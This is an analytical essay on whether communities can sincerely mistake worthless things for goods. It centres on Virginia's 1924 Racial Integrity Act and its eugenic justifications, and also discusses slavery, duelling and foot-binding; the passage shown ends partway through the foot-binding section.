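# When communities mistake what is good: Goodhart's law, moral revision and trust in present moral judgement

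## What does it mean to mistake something for a good?

In the first half of the twentieth century, governments, scientists and ordinary citizens in several countries sincerely believed that racial purity was a good, and the governments passed laws on marriage, immigration and sterilisation to protect it. Hardly anyone now thinks it has any value, and most people consider what those governments did for it to be among the worst crimes in history.

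The case raises a problem in ethics and in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral judgements are and whether any are true. In *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress*, Stokes (2017) asks how anyone can be sure of today's moral beliefs when earlier ones proved mistaken. This worry can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Past communities sincerely took things to be good that were not good.
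2. The members of those communities could not tell, from the inside, that they had made this mistake.
3. People today resemble them in the respects that matter.
4. So people today may also be taking things to be good that are not, and their judgements may fail against values that nobody yet knows.

The word "sincerely" matters because a slave-owner who knew that slavery was wrong and kept slaves for the money gives nobody a reason to doubt their own honest judgement. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, suspects that people who did grave wrongs, such as crusaders, inquisitors, colonisers and men who killed their wives for honour, commonly saw themselves in a good light. He finds it hard to believe that so many people were pretending. He also says that he is no historian and that this is largely his own impression, so the premise that these people were sincere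 still needs evidence case by case.

"Could not tell" is harder to define, because it can mean that the person was careless or that no amount of care would have helped. Palliser (2018) recounts how the philosopher Dietrich von Hildebrand changed his mind about this. In 1922 von Hildebrand traced all moral blindness to an attitude the person had taken up, which made the person responsible for it. By 1957 he allowed that tradition and education alone could make someone partly blind through no fault of their own, though Palliser complains that he never explained how. The argument depends on this blameless kind of blindness, because a conscientious person today could expect to avoid moral blindness if it were always the person's own fault.

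In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell say that people have often been wrong about morality and that there is no reason to think the sources of their errors have gone away. They cite psychological research on bias, motivated reasoning, and false beliefs that survive correction. This is decent evidence that people today have the same sort of minds as their ancestors, but it doesn't show whether people today have better ways of catching one another's mistakes.

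Values that nobody yet knows may be quite ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces a long list of goods that the philosopher William Frankena published in 1973, from life and knowledge to adventure and novelty. The list omits wildernesses and animal species, which a growing number of people now think are valuable in themselves. Frankena might have replied that his list covered them implicitly. But adding goods to a list is a mild correction. The argument is alarming only if some unrecognised good would override or overturn the goods that people already recognise.

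### Final goods, proxies and moral revision

A final good is something people value for its own sake, and an instrumental good is something they value for what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a chain of questions. Someone asked why it is good to help a person in need might answer that it is good for people to have what they need. Asked why that is good, they might say that it pleases those people. Eventually they can only answer "it just is", and the thing they say this about is what they value for its own sake.

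Korsgaard, in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates this distinction from the one between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from elsewhere. Philosophers often confuse the two distinctions. Someone may treasure a grandmother's ring for its own sake even though all its value comes from the grandmother. Langton (2007) reports Korsgaard's charge that moral philosophy has "got into a mess" by missing the difference.

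On Korsgaard's definition, "final" and "instrumental" describe how people value a thing, not whether it deserves to be valued that way. A community can value racial purity as a final good and be wrong to do so.

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for intrinsic value that also helps to sort these cases, which is to imagine the thing existing entirely by itself and ask whether its existence would be good. A believer in racial purity could picture a population of unmixed descent that was no healthier, happier or more peaceful than any other. A believer who still found something splendid in it was treating purity as a final good, while one who saw nothing good in it had wanted health or peace and was wrong about how to get them.

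People can mistake something for a good without wanting what is bad. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates observes that many people will settle for seeming just or honourable, but that nobody settles for a good that only seems so. He says every soul pursues what is really good but is "baffled" about what that is. Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, concludes from this that "apparent goods" are the things people take to be really good, not a separate class of object that some people happen to prefer. On this picture, a person who misidentifies a good is still trying to get it right.

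A proxy is something people pursue or measure in place of a good that is harder to identify. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare, citations for good research. Some proxies capture part of the good, while others capture none of it and are merely correlated with it. In all of Neth's examples, people can still say which good the proxy stands for. The owner of a step counter, for instance, knows that steps are not health. The argument about moral error rests on the stranger assumption that a community has mistaken the proxy for the good itself.

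Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure their target. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, made the original remark in a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He wrote that when a government tries to use an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". In his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), he calls the remark "a jocular footnote". He had seen his own estimate of how much money the British would hold, given their incomes and the interest rate, break down within a couple of years. In most developed countries in those years, the estimate that failed worst was nearly always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.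 Applying the law to ethics assumes that a moral ideal can behave like a monetary statistic.

Moral revision is a lasting change in what a community judges good, bad, required or permitted, whether or not the change is an improvement. Moral progress is a revision that is an improvement by some stated standard. Buchanan and Powell likewise divide any claim of progress into a descriptive part (the change happened) and a normative part (it was for the better). Their example is honour, which for women once meant largely chastity and submissiveness, and for men a readiness to answer insults with violence. That idea has given way to one closer to integrity and dignity. A historian can establish that the change took place, but calling the new idea better also requires a moral argument.

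Behaviour can also improve without any change in moral judgement. Buchanan and Powell cite a roughly fiftyfold fall in European homicide rates over five and a half centuries. If the early part of that fall happened only because stronger states and growing markets meant that killing no longer served people's interests, as some historians think, it involved no moral revision.

### Four errors that look alike

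Suppose a village forbids mothers to hold their newborns for the first week because everyone there believes that touch brings fever. The villagers rightly want their children to live, but their rule rests on a false factual belief. A harbour town makes a different mistake when it pays a pension to the widows of drowned sailors but not to the widows of foreign crewmen off the same ships. The townspeople know that hunger is bad, but they leave some hungry people out of their moral concern. In a monastery that values both quiet and the lives of its monks, the abbot punishes a novice for shouting a warning when a beam starts to fall. The monastery is right to value both, but the abbot wrongly ranks quiet above life.

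Suppose the people of a valley think it good in itself for all of a person's ancestors to have been born on the east bank of the river. They don't expect this to bring health or luck, they care about people from the west bank as much as anyone else, and they would set the concern aside to save a life. Yet they spend years on genealogies, turn down marriages that would have made them happy, and grieve when a line breaks, all for something that is worth nothing.

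Only the valley has misidentified a good in the strict sense. The village would drop its rule if it learned how fevers spread, but the valley has no false belief about rivers or ancestry to correct.

Plato's own notion of the mistake, as Barney reads it, is broader. She borrows an example from the scholar Gerasimos Santas, in which a diner who wants pepper reaches for the salt. He has misperceived what is in front of him, and can correct the mistake by reading the label. At the other end of the spectrum she puts Archelaus, the tyrant in Plato's *Gorgias*, who wants power and wrongly thinks it good to have without wisdom. His error may involve a whole network of false beliefs about value, and he is likely to resist correction fiercely. Barney holds that both men make the same kind of cognitive mistake. That may be right as an account of desire, but the difference between them matters more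 for the question of how far to trust present moral judgement, because it is unclear what the tyrant could check to discover his error.

Real cases are seldom as clear-cut as the valley. Williams imagines two anti-Semites who both call for genocide. One believes that death is the just punishment for rejecting Jesus, the other that all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. Williams thinks neither is much guiltier than the other, which seems right, but evidence about conspiracies is relevant only to the second one's belief. Many actual persecutors held both sorts of belief at once. Believers in racial purity, for example, had theories about heredity and discounted the people they excluded, and many of them also seem to have admired purity for its own sake.

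The errors also reinforce one another. Buchanan and Powell describe a society that bars women or people of colour from all but the most basic education and confines them to menial work. They then get little chance to show what they can do, so everyday experience seems to confirm the belief that they are less capable, which was the excuse for barring them. A member of such a society who looks for evidence of this belief will find plenty, all of it produced by the discrimination.

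How much the argument can prove depends on which kinds of error people made. If every past horror came from bad facts, narrow concern or bad ranking, then people in the past wanted roughly the right things but were wrong about how to get them, who should have them, or which mattered most. That would still be worrying, but it would lend little support to the idea that there are unknown values that would overturn our present ones. Williams's list of ways a society might be going badly wrong covers who has moral standing, what treatment is healthy, how to weigh one person's claims against another's, how to respond to injustice, and which evils are one's own business. It has no separate entry for valuing something worthless. Some of his historical examples come closer, especially the noblemen and clergy who took pride in lives of idleness. So his survey is much better evidence of grave moral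 error in general than of misidentified goods in particular.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People who find the argument convincing sometimes draw different conclusions from it. The mildest is that some present moral judgements are wrong. A stronger one is that some are wrong and nobody can tell which. The strongest is that no moral judgement deserves trust.

Anyone who makes many judgements should expect a few of them to be wrong, however sure they feel of each one. The historical record adds a reason to expect that some of these errors are grave. Williams argues only for this conclusion and deliberately does not say which practice is the catastrophic one. The useful evidence for it is how many past societies went badly wrong, along with some reason to think that people today are like them.

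That count does not establish that nobody can tell which judgements are bad. Establishing that would require evidence about whether anyone at the time saw the mistake, on what grounds, and whether their neighbours could have followed the reasoning. A society that ignored good critics was in a different position from one in which nobody had thought of the objection. Williams thinks there may be errors of the second sort today, on issues that no one has yet raised.

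Buchanan and Powell argue that moral judgements are less reliable when a powerful group never has to answer to the people it rules. They cite a letter, quoted in Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, from an aristocratic woman in pre-revolutionary France to her daughter. She writes as a fond grandmother, then mentions in passing that the authorities have killed fourteen of her neighbours, breaking a tax protester on the wheel and hanging the others, and approves of the example this sets. If inequality of that kind distorts judgement, then judgements formed under it deserve more suspicion than others, and "nobody can tell which" is too strong.

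A list of past mistakes is poor evidence for the sceptical conclusion that no moral judgement deserves trust, because past communities were not wrong about everything. Williams describes Romans who were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, and he counts that as progress, though they went on crucifying people and keeping slaves. A sceptic needs to identify a defect shared by all moral judgements, including the true ones. Buchanan and Powell treat every current moral belief as provisional, but they stop well short of scepticism, since they still count the decline of slavery as progress.

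Some philosophers think that scepticism refutes itself once it is stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* reports that they ask whether the sceptic really doesn't know that slavery is wrong. The entry treats such charges as too easy, and they may well be when the sceptic has independent reasons. They have more force against the argument from history, which starts from the present moral judgement that racial purity was not a good. Someone who stops trusting all present moral judgements can no longer rely on that premise.

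## How did racial purity come to count as a good, and how did it lose that standing?

Virginia first banned marriage between white and non-white people in 1691, and some version of the ban lasted until 1967. Over those years the state's judges, doctors and campaigners wrote a good deal about why the white race should stay unmixed, and their writing shows what they thought purity was good for.

### What supporters said purity was good for

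Many of the arguments were about health. Lombardo's *Miscegenation, Eugenics, and Racism* (1987) collects opinions from 1869 to 1883 in which American courts upheld bans on intermarriage. Georgia's judges wrote that the children of mixed couples were generally sickly, and weaker than people of either unmixed race. Missouri's judges accepted that if such children married one another, they could not have children. Both claims were false, and many families in the South were evidence against the second.

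Other judges appealed to social order or to God. A Tennessee court predicted calamity for later generations if the races merged. An Alabama court held that God had made the two races distinct, and that keeping them apart served the peace and happiness of both Black and white people. In 1878 Virginia's highest court cited public morals, physical development, southern civilisation and the destiny assigned by the Almighty.

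By the 1920s supporters could also appeal to eugenics, a movement to improve human heredity by controlling who has children. The British scientist Francis Galton had coined the word in 1883. Eugenicists thought most human ills were hereditary, and that the human race could be perfected if the "fit" had more children and the "unfit" fewer. Dorr (1999), in *Arm in Arm*, describes how their theories shifted the Southern argument for racial separation from culture to biology. Eugenicists claimed that when races mixed, the traits of the "weaker" one dominated in the children, so mixing would eventually destroy white civilisation.

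Eugenics reached its American peak in the Progressive Era, the decades of social reform around the start of the twentieth century, and its supporters saw it as one of those reforms. Three men led the campaign in Virginia. John Powell was a well-known concert pianist and composer, and Earnest Sevier Cox sold real estate and wrote about race. Walter Ashby Plecker was a physician who ran the state's Bureau of Vital Statistics, which recorded births, marriages and deaths. The Library of Virginia credits Plecker with training midwives and introducing eye drops that saved newborns from blindness caused by syphilis. He presumably saw his work on race as another contribution to public health.

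Powell and Cox founded the Anglo-Saxon Clubs of America in Richmond in 1922. Members had to be white, native-born men of good moral character, and Dorr reports that the clubs avoided the tactics of the Ku Klux Klan. They lobbied for laws and wrote of protecting "all that is highest and holiest". She adds that Virginia relied more than the rest of the South on courts and "scientific" solutions to keep the races apart, and less on mob violence. Members could therefore think themselves better than lynch mobs and better informed about heredity than their grandfathers.

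The belief in racial purity that Virginia wrote into law in 1924 was a moral revision, not simply an old, unexamined prejudice, and its supporters took it for moral progress. Plecker and Powell thought their moral judgement had improved on the past, which makes the case more awkward for anyone who trusts present moral judgement for the same reason.

### The Racial Integrity Act

Governor E. Lee Trinkle of Virginia signed the Racial Integrity Act on 20 March 1924. The state already banned marriage between white and Black people, but the Act narrowed the legal definition of "white". In 1866 the legislature had classed anyone with at least one-quarter African ancestry as "colored", and in 1910 it lowered the fraction to one-sixteenth. Under the 1910 rule, a person with a single Black great-great-great-grandparent was legally white and could marry a white person. The 1924 Act counted as white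 only people with "no trace whatsoever" of any ancestry other than Caucasian.

The Act made one exception, for people with one-sixteenth or less American Indian ancestry and no other non-white ancestry, who still counted as white. Many of Virginia's leading families claimed descent from Pocahontas, the daughter of a Native American chief, and the English colonist John Rolfe. Without the exception, the Act would have classified them as non-white.

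In *The New Virginia Law to Preserve Racial Integrity*, the bulletin that announced the law, Plecker (1924) estimated that the state had 10,000 to 20,000 "near white" people, "possibly more", whose ancestry was partly Black. He didn't explain where the number came from. Some had declared themselves white, sent their children to white schools and married white people. He thought only "the more thoughtful people of Virginia" knew about the problem, and warned that without radical measures the races would merge completely, as they had nearly everywhere else they lived side by side.

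His remedy was a registry in which anyone born before 14 June 1912, when an earlier law on birth registration took effect, could file a certificate of their "racial composition" for twenty-five cents. Lying on the form was a felony that carried a year in prison. The original bill had made registration compulsory, but legislators dropped this requirement because it would have cost too much and, according to Dorr, because it might have classified "good" families as "mongrel". Plecker hoped that ten or twenty thousand people would register within weeks, so that the fees could pay for typewriters, clerks and a campaign of "educational propaganda".

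Officials rarely arrested people for intermarriage. They mostly enforced the Act by refusing marriage licences and writing letters. Dorr prints one that Plecker sent in April 1924 to a white woman in Lynchburg, whose midwife had reported the baby's father as white, while the city's health department said the father was Black. Plecker wrote, "It is an awful thing," and told her that the child could not attend a white school or ever marry a white person in Virginia, and that she must keep the child from mixing with white children.

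The definition came before a court within months. A county clerk who believed that Atha Sorrells was of mixed race had refused her a licence to marry Robert Painter, a white man. The judge, Holt (1924), in *Atha Sorrells v. A. T. Shields, Clerk, Petition for Mandamus*, pointed out that nobody could prove they met the definition. He estimated that a person has thirty-two million grandfathers over twenty-five generations, and asked who could prove that none of them was foreign. He also noted that "Caucasian" had no agreed meaning, and that one authority's definition excluded Hungarians but included Arabs and the Ainu of Japan. He read the Act as excluding only people with an "appreciable amount" of other ancestry, and ordered the clerk to issue the licence.

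But Holt also declared himself "in cordial sympathy" with the purpose of the law. He wrote that white Virginians stood for the preservation of their race, "whether it be based upon pride, prejudice or instinct". Someone who wanted purity for the sake of healthy children would care whether the theory of heredity was true. Holt had just shown what was wrong with the racial science in the statute, yet he still wanted to preserve the race, which is close to valuing purity as a final good.

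### What the law did to people

The Act badly harmed Virginia's Native American tribes. Plecker believed that all native-born Virginia Indians had some Black ancestry and that people were claiming to be Indian to pass into white society. According to the National Park Service's *The Racial Integrity Act, 1924*, the legislature strengthened his position in 1930 by classing anyone with "one drop" of Black ancestry as colored. In 1943 he sent local officials a county-by-county list of the surnames of families he accused of trying to pass as Indian or white. In a circular that year, he complained that clerks had accepted many "false" Indian birth certificates, and he asked for the power to write people's recorded pedigrees on the back.

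Tribal leaders call the result a "paper genocide". In Mixed Race Studies' *Doctor's quest to engineer a "master race" in the early 1900s*, Kenneth Branham, a chief of the Monacan, describes being unable to claim any identity: "We're not black. And we're not white." Some families left the state. The damage also outlasted the law, because a tribe seeking federal recognition has to document an unbroken line of descent, and Plecker had spent three decades corrupting the records. Seven Virginia tribes now have federal recognition, which brings grants, the return of ancestral remains and a way to place land in trust.

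Virginia enacted a statute for the forced sterilisation of people in state institutions on the same day that the Racial Integrity Act became law. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Virginia Passes Acts Seeking To 'Purify The White Race'* quotes the sterilisation statute's promise of a "benefit both to themselves and society". The Supreme Court upheld the statute in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, other states copied it, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people across the country. Carrie Buck, the woman in that case, was a poor white inmate whom the state called feebleminded. The evidence against her included a child born outside marriage, whom she had conceived when she was raped. Dorr reports that the lawyers on both sides colluded to ensure the law survived. Virginia did not repeal it until 1974.

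The sterilisation law suggests that white Virginians applied the ideal of purity to their own race as well as to others. Eugenicists thought that "unfit" white people could also spoil the white race, and they were willing to sterilise them to prevent it.

### How purity lost its standing

Courts began to reject bans on interracial marriage before most of the public did. California's Supreme Court struck down that state's ban in 1948. Virginia's highest court upheld its state's ban in *Naim v. Naim* in 1955, holding that the state could legitimately act to prevent "the corruption of blood" and "the obliteration of racial pride".

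In June 1958 Mildred Jeter, who had Black and Native American ancestry, married Richard Loving, a white man, in Washington, D.C. They returned to Virginia, where a grand jury indicted them. They pleaded guilty in January 1959, and the judge, Leon Bazile, suspended a one-year jail sentence on condition that they not return to the state together for twenty-five years. When they later asked him to set the conviction aside, he refused. Bazile (1965), in *Opinion of Judge Leon M. Bazile*, called their marriage "a most serious crime" and quoted the Virginia court's 1878 opinion on social order and public morality. In his best-known argument, he said God had put the races on separate continents and so did not intend them to mix.

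In 1967 the state's lawyers told the US Supreme Court that the scientific evidence about interracial marriage was "substantially in doubt", and asked the justices to defer to the legislature. Plecker's bulletin had treated the danger as a biological certainty. The state no longer claimed that certainty, yet it wanted the same law. If purity had mattered only as a means to health, doubt about the biology should have made its defenders less committed to it.

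The justices ruled unanimously for the Lovings on 12 June. Virginia had argued that its law treated the races equally because it punished both partners. Chief Justice Warren (1967), in *Loving v. Virginia*, replied that the state banned only interracial marriages involving a white person. A Black Virginian could legally marry an Asian one. He concluded that the law's purpose was "to maintain White Supremacy". Sixteen states still had such bans, and fourteen others had repealed theirs in the previous fifteen years.

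Virginia's legislature repealed what was left of the Racial Integrity Act in 1975. In 2001, the historian Egloff notes, it denounced both the Act and eugenics for promoting racism.

Public opinion took longer to change. When Gallup first polled Americans about marriage between Black and white people in 1958, 4% approved and 94% disapproved. In 1968, a year after the *Loving* decision, only 20% approved, and approval did not reach a majority until 1997. *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007) gives the results by race from 1968, and Gallup's later reports continue the series.

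| Year | All adults approving | White adults | Black adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 4% | no figure |
| 1968 | 20% | 17% | 56% |
| 1978 | 36% | 33% | 66% |
| 1991 | 48% | 44% | 70% |
| 1997 | 64% | 61% | 77% |
| 2007 | 77% | 75% | 85% |
| 2013 | 87% | 84% | 96% |
| 2021 | 94% | 93% | 96% (all non-white adults) |

The 94% in Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) appears to be the latest figure. In a February 2025 newsletter, Gallup (2025) said it had last asked the question in 2021.

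Support for racial separation declined partly because some believers died, but many people also changed their minds as adults. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* compares the same age groups in 1991 and 2011, and approval rose by at least thirty points in every group. The poll can't show whether people changed their minds because they heard better arguments, got to know mixed couples, or noticed that disapproval had become embarrassing.

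### What a poll about marriage can measure

Gallup asked people whether they approved of interracial marriages, not whether they valued racial purity. A parent in 1958 might have disapproved out of fear of what the neighbours would do to the couple. A third of Black respondents disapproved in 1968, and probably few of them were worried about keeping the white race pure. The 94% who disapproved in 1958 must therefore have included some people who put little or no value on purity.

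Approval of interracial marriage is better evidence, because someone who thought racial purity a great good would find it hard to approve of marriages that end it. But people can approve of such marriages for others and still object to them in their own family, and some respondents may have given the answer they thought respectable. Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* (2013) reported that Black-white couples made up less than 1% of married couples in 2010. That share reflects where people live and whom they meet as well as whom they are willing to marry.

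Axios' *Survey* (2026) reports on a newer poll, in which Gallup and the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, asked nearly 5,000 adults more directly about their behaviour in 2025. About a quarter said that their partner had a different racial or ethnic background, and 83% said that race was "not important at all" when they chose friends. The researchers warned that such answers are not the same as observed behaviour, and found that people's actual networks were more segregated than one would expect from each group's share of the population. Together, the polls make it very likely that few Americans now see racial purity as a good worth protecting, but they are much weaker evidence that race has stopped influencing how people live.

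### Who was the community?

The people who made the Act were a narrow group, so it is misleading to say that "Virginia" believed in racial purity. Powell took it for granted that the state restricted Black people's right to vote. The Anglo-Saxon Clubs drew on the white elite, excluded women, and had a little over 400 members in 1923. Almost two thousand people signed the petition for the Act.

It is less clear how much the rest of white Virginia cared. Dorr found nine newspaper articles about the Racial Integrity bill in February 1924, against more than twenty about a bill for women's equal rights, and the racial bill passed with far less argument. Plecker complained that "public sentiment must be so aroused" before mixing would stop. Most white people may have been indifferent, or they may have agreed so completely that there was little to discuss. The historian J. Douglas Smith, whom the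 Library of Virginia quotes, favours something like the second explanation. In his view the clubs played on white people's fears and also "tapped into the assumptions" on which white supremacy already rested.

Letters to the *Richmond Times-Dispatch* fit Smith's view. In early 1926 the newspaper ran a series by Powell describing about eighty alleged cases of race mixing, most of which he blamed on white women. Several readers objected that the real problem was white men who fathered children with Black women, and that the law should make those men support the children. Most of these readers still wanted the races kept apart.

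As examples of decay, Powell also described a wife who learned that her husband had some Black ancestry and stayed with him, and a farmer's wife who refused to hand over a mixed-race baby because "the child was her own flesh and blood". Dorr cautions that nobody knows whether the cases were real. If they were, these white Virginians thought that a marriage or a child mattered more than racial purity.

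The people harmed by the Act protested from the start. In March 1925 Plecker wrote to George Nelson, chief of the Rappahannock, that old records listed his relatives as "colored" and that the Bureau could not classify them as Indians. The Library of Virginia has published part of the correspondence that followed. Nelson wrote to the Indian Rights Association that officials before the Civil War had listed his people as free Black people to avoid listing them as Indians, and that the tribe had already spent nearly two thousand dollars to establish its identity. He also wrote to Frank Speck, an anthropologist who had studied the tribe. Speck replied that Plecker's campaign was the work of fanatics "who close their eyes to things contradicting their opinions". He offered his own published report as evidence, but feared that interference by a northerner would only make things worse.

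Many Virginians also went to court over their classification. Sorrells won, but the Library of Virginia describes her victory as an exception.

Some of this protest did not challenge purity itself. Sorrells won because the judge accepted that she was white enough. Nelson stressed that the Rappahannock had lived apart and married among themselves since 1856, and a newspaper caption from the period reports that members of his tribe and of the Chickahominy objected to sharing a high school with Black pupils. Any admission of Black ancestry would have cost members of either tribe their legal identity, so they had every reason to argue within Plecker's categories, and it is hard to tell from their words whether they accepted those categories.

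Gallup's 1968 figures are better evidence of outright disagreement. That year, 56% of Black respondents approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17% of white respondents. This 39-point gap is large, but it is not a safe guide to opinion in 1924, because the civil rights movement and the *Loving* decision came in between. Claims that "Americans" once opposed interracial marriage describe white opinion, which dominated the totals because most respondents were white.

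This weakens one premise of the argument from past error, namely that people could not tell from the inside that they were mistaken. Speck could tell in 1925, and so could Nelson, at least about what the registry was doing to his own people. The legislators who passed the Act had critics, but had arranged their institutions so that they seldom had to listen to them.

### A sincere mistake or an excuse for domination?

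The argument also requires that supporters of purity sincerely thought it good. Lombardo, who read the private letters between Powell and Plecker, calls eugenics a "convenient facade". He argues that the two men were prejudiced long before they had a scientific theory, and that the true motive for the Act was to keep white people supreme and Black people economically and socially inferior. If he is right, purity was an excuse, and Virginia is an example of people pursuing their own advantage.

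Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The legislators protected only the white race's "integrity", counted the supposed descendants of Pocahontas as white, and abandoned compulsory registration when it threatened respectable families. Only two of the eighty cases in Powell's series involved white men's relations with Black women.

However, some of these facts are weaker evidence against the sincere reading than they look. Powell explained that children of Black mothers stayed on the Black side of the colour line, whereas children of white mothers usually grew up among white people and might marry them. The argument is repellent, but someone who sincerely wanted to keep the white population unmixed would make it. A person could also sincerely value only white purity. The Pocahontas exception is harder to reconcile with sincerity, but Powell and Plecker tried to narrow it in 1926 and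 the legislature refused. The legislators seem to have stopped caring about purity when it inconvenienced powerful white families, but the activists did not.

Plecker's letters also suggest that his belief in racial purity was sincere. He sent Powell copies of his official correspondence for more than twenty years, and his private tone matched his public one. When he retired at eighty-five, he worried that his successor might take no interest in the subject and that the papers might be lost. People who use a principle as a pretext don't usually maintain the pretence for decades in letters to a friend who knows about it. According to an extract at Mixed Race Studies, Powell said it was "not enough" to segregate Black people on trains and restrict their votes while their ancestry could still enter the white population. He was treating segregation as a means to purity, the reverse of what we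 would expect on the domination reading.

Lombardo's evidence strongly supports a narrower claim, that the science of heredity did not persuade these men of anything they did not already believe. But an old prejudice can be sincere, and this one included the conviction that white purity was precious. Most likely, the activists believed in purity, the belief also kept people like them in a dominant position, and they never had to find out whether purity or their position mattered more to them. Present judgements raise the same problem of distinguishing beliefs that people hold for good reasons from beliefs that merely suit them.

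It is also hard to say which kind of mistake they made. Much of it was factual, as with the claims about sickly children, and much of it was a failure of concern for people such as the mother in Lynchburg and the Monacan. Holt's remark suggests a misidentified good in the strict sense, as does the fact that the defence of purity survived every change in the reasons for it, from the courts of the 1870s to eugenics to Bazile's separate continents. But the wish to stay dominant would have produced the same pattern, since white Virginians benefited from the law whichever reason they gave for it.

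## What other supposed goods have communities given up?

Besides racial purity, communities have given up slavery, duelling, foot-binding and enforced religious uniformity, all of which respectable people once defended as good. People have also made the opposite mistake by condemning homosexuality, which is harmless. Many defenders of the abandoned practices wanted things that almost everyone still wants, so these cases are weaker evidence for unknown values than they first appear.

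### Slavery as a "positive good"

Most people who defended slavery over the centuries did not claim that it was good. A historian of slavery, reviewing the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) in The New York Review of Books, notes that Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas saw it as a necessary part of an imperfect world. Most politicians in the American South apologised for it until the 1830s, according to St. Olaf College's introduction to Calhoun's *The "Positive Good" of Slavery*. Then abolitionists grew louder, and in 1831 Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia that terrified white southerners. The Bill of Rights Institute's introduction to Calhoun's *Slavery as a Positive Good* describes the new claim that slavery was good as partly a response to the abolitionists and the revolt.

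John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, gave that defence its name on 6 February 1837, when he urged the Senate to reject petitions against slavery. In his *Speech on Abolition Petitions* he said that the peace and happiness of both races depended on slavery. He claimed that it had civilised enslaved people, and that those who were sick or old were better off in their masters' care than paupers were in European poorhouses. He also thought slavery spared the South the conflict between labour and capital that troubled the North.

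These claims are all about slavery's effects. Care in old age and social peace are real goods, so the argument rested on false beliefs about how enslaved people lived, and on ignoring what they wanted. But Calhoun also said that slavery had grown up with southern society "be it good or bad", and that ending it would "destroy us as a people". He would have kept slavery even if it were bad, so his defence did not depend on the comparison with poorhouses. He did not want the Senate to discuss the petitions at all, because he thought even "the most unquestionable right" becomes doubtful once people treat it as debatable.

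Enslaved people did not need to be convinced that slavery was wrong, and in the United States a civil war ended it before most white southerners were convinced. In Britain, Parliament voted to ban the slave trade in 1807 and to free some 800,000 people in the colonies in 1833. Historians still disagree about why. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the Caribbean colonies had been in decline since American independence and that slavery no longer suited British capitalism. From the 1970s, Roger Anstey, Seymour Drescher and David Eltis showed that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. Abolition was therefore expensive, which rules out the simplest explanation based on self-interest.

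Appiah explains the British campaign against slavery in terms of honour. Industrial cities competed to send the largest petitions, and workers came to feel that slavery dishonoured anyone who laboured for a living. About 1.5 million people signed petitions in the last months of the campaign. The reviewer agrees that honour mattered but thinks Appiah underrates moral argument, because he treats the arguments as old and unchanging. Many Britons first met them in the late eighteenth century, shortly before the campaign began. Even the Quakers, who later led the campaign, were deeply involved in owning and trading slaves until about 1760. This timing is decent evidence that moral argument contributed to the change in Britain.

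People still value care for the old and peace between workers and employers, and now pursue both through pensions and labour law. Hardly anyone still values being another person's master.

### Duelling and honour

In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then Britain's prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had publicly accused him of dishonesty. Wellington fired and missed, and Winchilsea fired into the air. Duelling went against the common law, the Church and Wellington's own inclinations, but a gentleman who ignored such an insult lost his honour. Appiah takes honour to mean, at its simplest, being entitled to respect and having self-respect.

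Wellington's duel showed at most that he would risk death to avoid looking like a coward, not whether he was honest. Critics had made objections of this sort for centuries with almost no effect, and duels became more common during the Napoleonic Wars. In Appiah's account, duelling declined after merchants, lawyers and doctors took it up in the early nineteenth century. This made it look vulgar to the aristocrats who had prized it, and cartoonists made fun of it. He concludes that ridicule did more than morality to end the custom.

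The reviewer in The New York Review of Books instead thinks that changes in social class and public opinion gave the old moral and legal arguments a force they had lacked. These explanations are hard to separate, since people laugh at a duel only if they already half-believe it is foolish. One English gentleman killed another in a duel as late as 1852, so the change was also slower than the cartoons suggest.

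People still want to be respected. Most would now say that Wellington was right to care about his reputation but should not have valued it above two lives.

### Foot-binding

For centuries, many Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet to keep them small. The custom was common among the wives and daughters of high-status men by the twelfth century, according to Ko's encyclopedia entry *Footbinding*. At first, binding only narrowed the foot. A harsher method, which bent the foot into an arch, came in with high heels around the sixteenth century. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analysed interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women, mostly from the countryside. About 57% of the women had had their feet bound, usually by their mothers and from about the age of five, and roughly a quarter of this group reported infections.

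Small feet were supposed to show refinement. Chao's *Poetry and Footbinding* connects this to the Song dynasty (960–1279), when scholars who had passed examinations replaced the old warrior nobility and delicacy in women became a mark of culture. Small feet were also taken as a sign of character, since shaping them took years of care. Matchmakers asked about a girl's feet before her face, and one woman said that "poorly bound feet are a sign of laziness".

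Above all, parents expected bound feet to bring a good marriage. In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, Fan and Wu (2023) argue that the civil service examinations let talented men of any background rise, while women could rise only by marrying them. Families therefore competed for these husbands by binding their daughters' feet. Fan and Wu compared Chinese counties and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a county's quota of examination places raised foot-binding by 17 percentage points. Binding was less common where the land suited rice better than wheat and farms therefore needed more work from women. They found no support for Chao's preferred theory that Han Chinese women bound their feet to set themselves apart from other peoples.

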